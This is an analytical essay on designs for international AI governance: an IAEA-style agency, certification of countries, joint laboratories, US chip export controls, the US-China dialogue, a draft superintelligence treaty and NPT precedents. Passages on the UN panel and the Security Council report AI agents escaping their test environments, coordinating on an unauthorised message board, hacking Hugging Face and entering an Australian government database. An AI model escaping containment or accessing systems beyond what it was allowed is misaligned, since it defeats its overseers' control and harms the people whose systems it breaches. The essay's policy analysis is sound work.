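Baruch's plan would have gathered nuclear materials and expertise in one body. According to Chesterman, President Eisenhower instead proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, to spread them widely among states that promised not to seek the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work on those terms in 1957.

All the agency's members vote in a General Conference once a year, but a 35-member Board of Governors supervises its work. The Board meets five times a year, appoints the agency's head and judges whether states are complying. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of the new members, mainly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference elects the other 22 by region. Each governor has one vote, none has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority. Chesterman credits this structure with making the agency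 more effective than most international bodies.

An AI agency could copy the practice of reserving seats for advanced states. This would guarantee the United States and China a place at every meeting without letting either block a finding against itself.

The IAEA has little power to give orders. Its inspectors enter a country under an agreement with the government, examine records and materials, and report to the agency's Board. If the Board finds a breach, it can tell the state to correct it, cut off the agency's assistance and refer the matter to the Security Council. In February 2006 the Board referred Iran by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Any permanent member could have vetoed the sanctions. The agency is also small. In 2021 Chesterman put its budget at about $700 million and its staff at around 2,500, less than a quarter the size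 of Tokyo's fire department.

States without nuclear weapons accepted inspection partly because they got help with reactors, medicine and farming. The states with the weapons kept their lead, and the NPT later made this arrangement law by dividing its members into two classes. As a result, the IAEA had almost no influence over the most heavily armed states. Chesterman quotes its official history, which describes it as "essentially irrelevant" to the nuclear arms race during the Cold War. An AI agency on the same terms might keep Brazil from building something dangerous while the United States and China continued as before.

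Chesterman nonetheless takes the IAEA as the model for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would uphold two main prohibitions, on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and on AI systems that pose a real risk of escaping control altogether. States would also have to prevent the use of any AI system that investigators could not trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. He rejects a public register of AI systems because at scale it could mean registering nearly every computer program.

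The agency would also write safety standards, share information about rogue systems and take reports of emergencies. He does not expect governments to report promptly. The Soviet Union at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, and states agreed on a treaty that required them to notify others only after the accident. He suspects states will accept a similar duty for AI before the first real emergency or soon after it.

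He argues that the leading states would agree because their lead will not last. The nuclear powers knew in the 1950s that others would catch up, and a country with the best autonomous weapons may likewise come to fear a world in which everyone has them. This is plausible for drones, which are cheap and spreading quickly. The argument is weaker for frontier models, because if a government expects that the first country to reach some level of capability will stay ahead for good, it has little reason to share control before then.

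The reward for everyone else is also harder to design. In the 1950s a country that wanted a reactor had few suppliers, but companies already sell access to frontier models around the world, and some developers give capable models away. An AI agency would have to offer something scarcer, such as computing time or trained staff for a national regulator. The reward can spread the danger, too. India's nuclear test of 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and a government that received a powerful model for designing vaccines might use it to design a pathogen.

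### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and his co-authors proposed an organisation that would certify countries, to avoid sending international inspectors into companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. Each state would put them into its own law and license its own developers, and the organisation would then audit the state's regulator. In the example from Hyderabad, India would decide whether to allow the training run, and the organisation would check whether India's system for making that decision met the standards.

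The pressure to comply would come from trade. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and they could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Certified states would trade mainly with one another in anything that involved AI.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, which elect a council of 36. The council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority, and a state that cannot meet a standard has to notify the other states. ICAO audits national aviation authorities but cannot ground an aircraft, so other governments impose penalties. In May 2021 American regulators judged that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of ICAO's standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico regained its rating in September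 2023 after improving the aviation authority.

The proposal's other model, the Financial Action Task Force, writes rules against money laundering. Its roughly 40 members decide by consensus, yet about 200 jurisdictions have committed to the rules, though most had little part in writing them. They comply because the Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat those countries as risky. The Task Force is less strict with the United States, its strongest member. In 2016 its evaluators found that the United States failed the standard on disclosing who really owns companies, but the Task Force did not list it.

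Certification requires less of governments than the other models do. Parliaments keep writing the laws, and companies show their secrets only to their own regulators. But certification is harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. An airport can identify an arriving aircraft, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an unlicensed model helped to design a shipment of brake pads, and services sold over the internet never pass through customs. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so it would leave out military systems such as Maven.

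If Chile and Kenya started the club without the United States or China, they would have to give up goods made with American and Chinese AI, which may soon include most manufactured goods. If the United States joined, staying out would cost most countries more than joining. But if China then stayed out, the club would be hard to distinguish from an American trade bloc.

### Building the models together

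A joint laboratory would replace some of the competition between states with shared work. People who propose one usually mention CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve countries founded in 1954. Each member state has one vote on its council, richer members pay more, and the scientists publish their results. A similar AI laboratory would give smaller members a share in models they could not afford alone. It would not limit non-members, just as CERN cannot stop China from building a particle collider.

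Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium" in 2023 to fill that gap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban everyone else from doing so. The plan resembles Baruch's authority and raises the same dispute over who would control it.

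Equal votes would probably not satisfy a country that supplied most of the chips and engineers. Intelsat, a consortium that governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, tied votes to investment, and the American member began with a 61 per cent share. The other members resented this and had negotiated the American share down by 1971. They succeeded partly because the United States needed foreign ground stations at the other end of each call. A leading AI state might not need its partners as much.

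CERN is also a misleading comparison because its discoveries have little military or commercial value, so its members lose little by publishing them. Urenco is a closer match. It grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together under joint government supervision. In its early years, A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs that later helped Pakistan build its bomb. A joint AI laboratory would have to guard something easier to copy than a centrifuge, and every member government would want to send its own staff.

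### What exists in late 2026

No international body has any of these powers over AI. The UN has only a panel of scientists and a regular meeting, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reported at the time that three earlier AI summits had produced only non-binding pledges.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel assesses evidence and cannot tell any state what to do, but its first months suggest it could still be useful. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a briefing in which the panel explained how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their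 test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A government with a dozen AI specialists could not have assembled that account alone. But the panel cannot demand a company's records, so it learns about such incidents from what companies and outside investigators choose to release.

States can also use advisory panels to choose which other states they work with. Canada and France announced an international AI panel in 2018, modelled on the one for climate change, and later attached it to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies. Chesterman interprets this as a wish to exclude China, and notes that the United States joined to counter China's approach to AI. The UN panel is at least accountable to a body in which both China and the United States have a vote.

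The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the panel's companion meeting, brings all member states together to compare policies. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. China supports both the Dialogue and the panel. Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends* reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said in May that the UN should play the central role in AI cooperation.

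China also wants an organisation of its own design. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a conference there in the summer of 2026. It was still a proposal on 31 July, when Fu briefed diplomats on the conference. 24 Chasa's *Китай проведе брифинг в ООН по Световната конференция за ИИ* (2026) relays a Chinese state media account that guests from more than 70 states and international organisations supported creating it. The account emphasises help for developing countries and shared benefits, and mentions neither voting rules nor inspections. On that description, the organisation would help poorer members, as the IAEA does, but would not require inspections in return.

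A group of mostly Western governments has been moving towards a stricter approach. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", supported by the European Union and 18 other countries, including Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey. The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed certain capability thresholds (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Agreeing to explore an institution commits states to little, and the proposed institution would convene states but not give them orders. China and the United States did not sign (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

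Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately suggested a "technology stability" board. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates financial rules but has no legal power to impose them.

The most detailed commitments came from Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluators checking compliance. This is close to the first half of Trager's scheme, but the second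 half is missing because nobody audits the national authorities and no one loses trade by ignoring them. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a ministerial briefing on frontier models. The Council had discussed AI in each of the previous three years, but the Center on International Cooperation calls this the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. To justify the subject, France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry. A European diplomat gave another reason in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, asking whether algorithms interacting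 with one another might one day start a war.

The heads of two leading developers asked governments to regulate their industry. According to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them. An OpenAI executive had told reporters the day before that he would ask for common benchmarks to measure what models can do and how well companies safeguard them.

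Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more specific. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) lists his requests:

- an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons
- common standards for testing models
- better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do
- an international system for reporting serious safety incidents

Most of this is work for an inspecting agency or a certifier, and none of it requires an owning authority. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe, but insisted that the problem was too big for one company. Both men have a commercial interest in a common standard, because it would bind their competitors and large companies can afford to comply with it. Still, their requests are evidence that developers consider shared testing workable.

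*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, went further and called for licences for frontier AI. Licensing requires someone with the power to refuse a licence, which none of Amodei's requests strictly requires. Bengio also told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. Yeni Safak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature", and he attributed it to the companies' own choices.

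Britain and France supported international rules. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and would seek a single set of global safety standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Neither minister said who should have the power to enforce the rules.

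Fu Cong also called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Much of his speech was about American power. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes his attack on "certain major Powers" that try to keep their lead through monopoly, and on countries that form an "us-versus-them clique". A certification club without China would fit that description. He also asked states to promote open-source AI. That would help poorer countries, but it is hard to combine with a limit on capability, because no agency can recall a model after the public has downloaded it. China has said that it wants regulation through the UN, but that does not commit it to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

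### The American case against a global regulator

The United States spoke against all of this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", and that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Several of his reasons deserve attention despite that wording.

He began with democratic accountability. According to Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*, he said that the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Americans who dislike a federal rule on AI can vote against the politicians who made it, but they could not vote out the board of an international agency, and many of the governments represented on that board would never have faced a free election.

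Kratsios also thinks central control would delay AI's benefits. In February 2026 he said that AI adoption cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. If an international board took two years to approve a model that could design better antibiotics, patients everywhere would wait, including those in countries willing to take the risk.

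A related argument, which Kratsios only hinted at, may be the strongest. Nobody knows yet how best to regulate frontier models, and separate national systems let countries learn from one another's mistakes. Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while France kept its reactors running, so anyone can compare the results. A single world regulator would rule out such comparisons, and its bad rules would apply everywhere. Governments that censor their citizens would also have a say in it. In 2012, 89 states signed a UN telecommunications treaty in Dubai that the United States and dozens of others refused to sign, largely because they feared it would help governments control the internet. An agency able to deny anyone computing power would be much more useful to censoring governments than that treaty.

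Finally, the United States and China are rivals in AI. Donald Trump told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was far ahead and that whoever wins in "superintelligence", his preferred name for AI, wins. If American companies obeyed a limit while a Chinese laboratory secretly broke it, the limit would give China the lead. Kratsios argued that the United States was already managing the risks. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* lists his examples as testing new models with their developers, clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities, and existing criminal law.

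The accountability argument doesn't cover people affected by an AI company in another country. That same day, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Even if Australians elect a government that regulates AI in Australia, they have no vote on how the United States supervises a company in San Francisco.

National regulation also does little to slow the race. Each government is tempted to regulate its own developers lightly because it fears falling behind, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. It is hard to rely on a regulator's caution when the country's president says that winning is what counts. Secret cheating is a danger in every agreement with China, including any that Washington negotiates directly, and the remedy is better verification.

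The objection to centralised control is persuasive against an owning authority or a monopoly laboratory, but much less so against certification, where national legislatures write the rules and national regulators grant the licences. The United States already belongs to ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, and it relied on ICAO's standards when it restricted Mexico's airlines. It could reasonably demand safeguards for an AI body, such as a narrow list of subjects, a reserved seat on the board and a ban on regulating the content of models' answers.

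Even if states reject a global regulator, one country can still restrict the choices of others. Kratsios pointed out in February that Trump had repealed an earlier export policy that put India in a "second tier" of buyers. The United States could restore the tiers at any time, and India would have no more say in that than China has in the current chip controls.

These replies may persuade other governments without changing American policy. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that many analysts expect little from a standards body that lacks American and Chinese support, and that the countries pushing hardest for one mostly use AI that others develop. Mexico fixed its aviation authority because its airlines wanted more flights to American cities. The governments that signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal have no comparably important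 market that they could close to the United States, at least while their hospitals, banks and armies depend on American models.

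## Starting with the leading powers

A limit that the United States and China both reject would leave out most of the world's AI computing power. Many proposals therefore start with one or both countries and bring in the others later.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) catalogued about 500 large clusters of AI chips. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. These shares are rough, because the catalogue covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and Chinese operators publish little. They are also twenty months old, and companies have built a great deal since.

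The figures show where the chips are, but their users may be elsewhere. A Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia, for example. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. American companies design most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Because so much of this chain uses American technology, Washington can restrict other countries' access to chips without their agreement.

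### The United States acting alone

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the department extended licensing worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries faced a national ceiling of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, which a government could double by signing a security agreement with Washington. The rule put ten European Union members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland, in the middle one, although all belong to a single market.

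The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It was formally repealed only by the current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same requirement applies when the computing power is for companies from other countries under American arms embargoes.

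The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, defines "significant" by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives the same number of H100s. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days.

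The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H100s for local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. No chip would move, but The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the change of use could require American permission. A supplier must also check who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not identify them, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

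Exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now requires a licence, whoever the final customer is. BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on, although it exempts most American companies operating in those countries. BIS may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

American lawyers disagree about whether even American law gives BIS this authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted it already had that power. If an American court found that BIS lacked the authority, the rule could fall without a challenge from any foreign government.

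The controls restrict access to the main ingredient of frontier models, but they are not a limit for everyone, which would also apply to the state that imposed it. The November rule puts no ceiling on what an American company may train in the United States, and it requires no safety tests. A Chinese company that let inspectors examine every stage of its training would need the same licence as one that allowed no inspections. BIS (2026) announced that the rule's purpose was to stop foreign companies from getting around existing restrictions, and it described the United States as the global leader in the technology. Bessent was more direct in his CNBC interview on 20 November, saying "We must stay ahead", according to *Bessent*, a report by Frudd (2026) for The Epoch Times.

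The controls could still help bring about an agreement. By limiting the number of companies at the frontier, they would leave fewer to inspect, and Washington could offer China better chips in return for accepting inspectors. That offer would require the United States to give up part of its lead, which the administration has said it will not do. The offer also loses value as China improves its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reports a Chinese consensus that further restrictions will only push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. For now, the controls secure a lead for the United States, and any restraint on dangerous training is a side effect.

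### The United States and China together

The United States and China distrust each other but have still agreed to talk about AI. South China Morning Post (2026) traces the dialogue to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, after which China's foreign ministry announced formal talks on AI. The first session took place between 20 and 23 September, during trade negotiations in New York and Washington. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, had set up the dialogue under the same arrangements.

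ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short accounts that the US and Chinese governments published at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council used almost the same words but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026". Each side also announced a communication channel for incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms for China.

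The two sides' different names for AI have little practical effect. Trump claimed that Xi liked his preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The leaders differed more on the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes both.

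The incident channel may be the more useful of the two promises. If an American company's AI agent accidentally shut down a hospital in Chengdu, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick, credible explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

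In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Even a clear duty to notify works only if the other state is willing to talk. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

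The AI dialogue could be suspended just as easily, since it depends on a trade truce that expires in January. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Military contacts might survive a trade dispute better. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed in September to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

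In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

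The promise about weapons rests mainly on Bessent's interview of 20 November, in which he described it in three ways. The first two descriptions differed over whether humans must take part in all military decisions or only in major ones, and the third was that no major military operation "should be launched" without a human being involved. A general who ordered an invasion and then let software choose every target would comply with the third version but break the first. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the promise. Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks is broader and does not mention weapons. As Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it, Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

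| Promise | Evidence for it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments in writing, September | Any duty to agree on rules |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments in writing, September | A definition of an incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, 10 November | A common standard, or a duty to hold back a model that fails |
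| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | A written text, a settled scope and a means of checking |
| "Moderate" regulation | Trump's remarks after Shenzhen | Any content |

Neither government promised to limit training or admit inspectors, and neither gave other countries a part in the arrangement. The new channel would not oblige the United States to warn Australia if another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database.

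The two governments may also struggle to agree on what happened in an incident. In the same interview, Bessent claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier.

### A draft treaty run by two states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of what a real agreement between the two might contain. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The paper defines superintelligence as AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, a far narrower idea than Trump's. It proposes stopping development of superintelligence until researchers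 know how to control it, which could take decades.

The draft sets two limits on training:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring.

Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would have stopped a model already in wide use when they wrote. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more capability from the same compute. For the same reason, they would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

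No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would take about five years to reach the computation limit above which training is banned, but only 18 days to reach the lower threshold, above which it needs approval. The chip limit would therefore be much more useful for preventing secret frontier models than for detecting every run that needed approval.

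An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could later admit other states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI. States that joined would get help with security and access to computing power for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of chip supplies, and as a last resort the coalition could disrupt their work on superintelligence.

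Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this unequal power. First, no agreement can work without the United States and China. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Second, an agreement is easier to change quickly when fewer parties have to approve.

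The first reason justifies giving each country a strong say over its own obligations, but not over other countries' obligations. It also applies to more countries than the draft would seat at first. The coalition would need the cooperation of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most new chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines used to make them, to track those chips. The Netherlands would be easy to seat, but Taiwan would be much harder because China claims the island as its territory and would be unlikely to accept it as an equal member of the council.

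Speed is a weaker reason to start with the leading powers than it seems, because how fast a body acts depends mainly on its voting rule. The fifteen members of the Security Council imposed worldwide rules on terrorist finance within seventeen days of the September 11 attacks, while two states that must both agree can deadlock for years. A council of two would be most likely to deadlock when relations between its members were worst, which is also when each would most suspect the other of cheating.

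The draft supports independent checks by each country on the other, which would make secret cheating harder. These checks would do little to stop both countries from agreeing to relax the rules, for instance by exempting their military projects. One remedy is to let the council tighten a limit at once but require approval from a wider group of members before it loosens one or grants an exemption. The two leading countries could then respond quickly to a sudden danger, but they could not exempt themselves from rules they applied to other countries, such as Brazil.

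Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and Bessent's interview a year later suggests that it still does not. Someone who puts the risk of extinction far below the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues use as an illustration could reasonably think these drawbacks outweigh the plan's benefits.

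### How two superpowers wrote the NPT

The NPT is the best precedent for a rule that two rivals drafted and most of the world then accepted. The idea came from Ireland, which in 1958 began pressing for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and in 1961 won unanimous support for a resolution in the General Assembly. A disarmament committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union, then negotiated the treaty in detail.

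The United States and the Soviet Union each presented a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965. For a long time they disagreed about whether NATO could share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany. After Washington dropped its plan for shared control, they submitted identical texts in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it.

Other governments could not change the main bargain between the five nuclear powers and everyone else, but they made it less one-sided. The 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others added a duty to negotiate on disarmament to the body of the treaty, along with stronger promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology. Italy objected to a permanent treaty, and the final version ran for 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it. West Germany and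 Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspectors.

The Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Some of the countries that mattered most were slower to accept it. Japan ratified in 1976. France and China, which had the bomb and could join as nuclear powers, waited until 1992. Argentina and Brazil joined later still. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. India objected that the treaty forbade other states to do what the five nuclear powers would go on doing.

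About 190 states eventually joined the treaty, so a rule drafted by the superpowers did spread. But their drafting also caused a lasting grievance among members and led three of the countries that most needed restraining to stay out. The grievance grew after 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and the states without nuclear weapons could no longer let it expire.

An AI agreement would be harder to start than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, and they could agree to a ban on new nuclear powers without giving up any warheads of their own. A ban on larger AI models would stop the two leading powers themselves. If they exempted themselves, the terms would resemble the NPT's, and some capable country would probably refuse to join, as India did.

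### What other states could bargain with

Middle powers have begun to talk about bargaining together. These are states with advanced economies that are not superpowers, such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. Canada's Mark Carney warned at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers would be at the mercy of the great powers if they did not act together. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal of September 2026 applied this idea to frontier models, though its signatories only asked for an institution and made no threats.

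Alex Amadori and colleagues go further in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that a coalition ban superintelligence among its members without waiting for the United States or China, then use trade restrictions to press other countries to join. The pressure would grow as more states joined. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle powers pool their talent and computing power to build frontier models of their own. That would give them something to offer in negotiations, but it would also add a competitor in frontier AI.

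Their best claim to leverage is their role in supplying chips. ASML's machines contain mirrors from the German company Zeiss, Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these governments acted together, they could slow the growth of computing power in both leading countries.

But the threat would take effect slowly. The United States and China would keep the chips they already had, and a ban on new lithography machines would reduce chip production only after some years. Refusing to service existing machines would do damage sooner, but it would also hurt TSMC and Samsung, and therefore Taiwan and South Korea. The United States could retaliate, because ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Washington has already used this kind of dependence to help persuade the Dutch government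 to restrict sales to China.

The leading powers can also deal with these countries one at a time. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July 2026. The United States can offer or refuse chips. Singapore signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September, and two months later Washington introduced new licences for five countries, including Singapore. Nothing suggests the appeal was the reason, but a government considering a confrontation over AI would know how easily its own chip supply could be restricted.

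A coalition would therefore do better to bargain over the terms of a deal between the leaders than to try to force one on them. In 1968 countries without nuclear weapons could win concessions because the NPT needed their signatures. A compute ceiling would need far fewer signatures, only those of the countries that supply the chip industry or could host very large data centres. Before agreeing to help track chips, these countries could demand seats on the council and the right to send their own inspectors to Texas and Inner Mongolia. Bolivia and Kenya have no such supply to withhold, so they would depend on the Netherlands and Japan to bargain for every member and not only for themselves.

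## Writing a limit that binds states equally

A coalition that bargains for all its members has to decide how to write an equal limit. Treaty writers have banned a weapon for everyone, given rivals the same ceiling, fixed a ratio between them, sorted states into two classes, or let poorer countries start later. How well each design worked depended a good deal on how unequal the parties were when they signed.

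### The same ban for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and forbids all 193 of its parties to make, keep or use chemical weapons. It made no exception for states that already had stockpiles, so the strongest states had to give up the most. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of what all the parties declared. Both finished destroying their stockpiles years after the Convention's deadline, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

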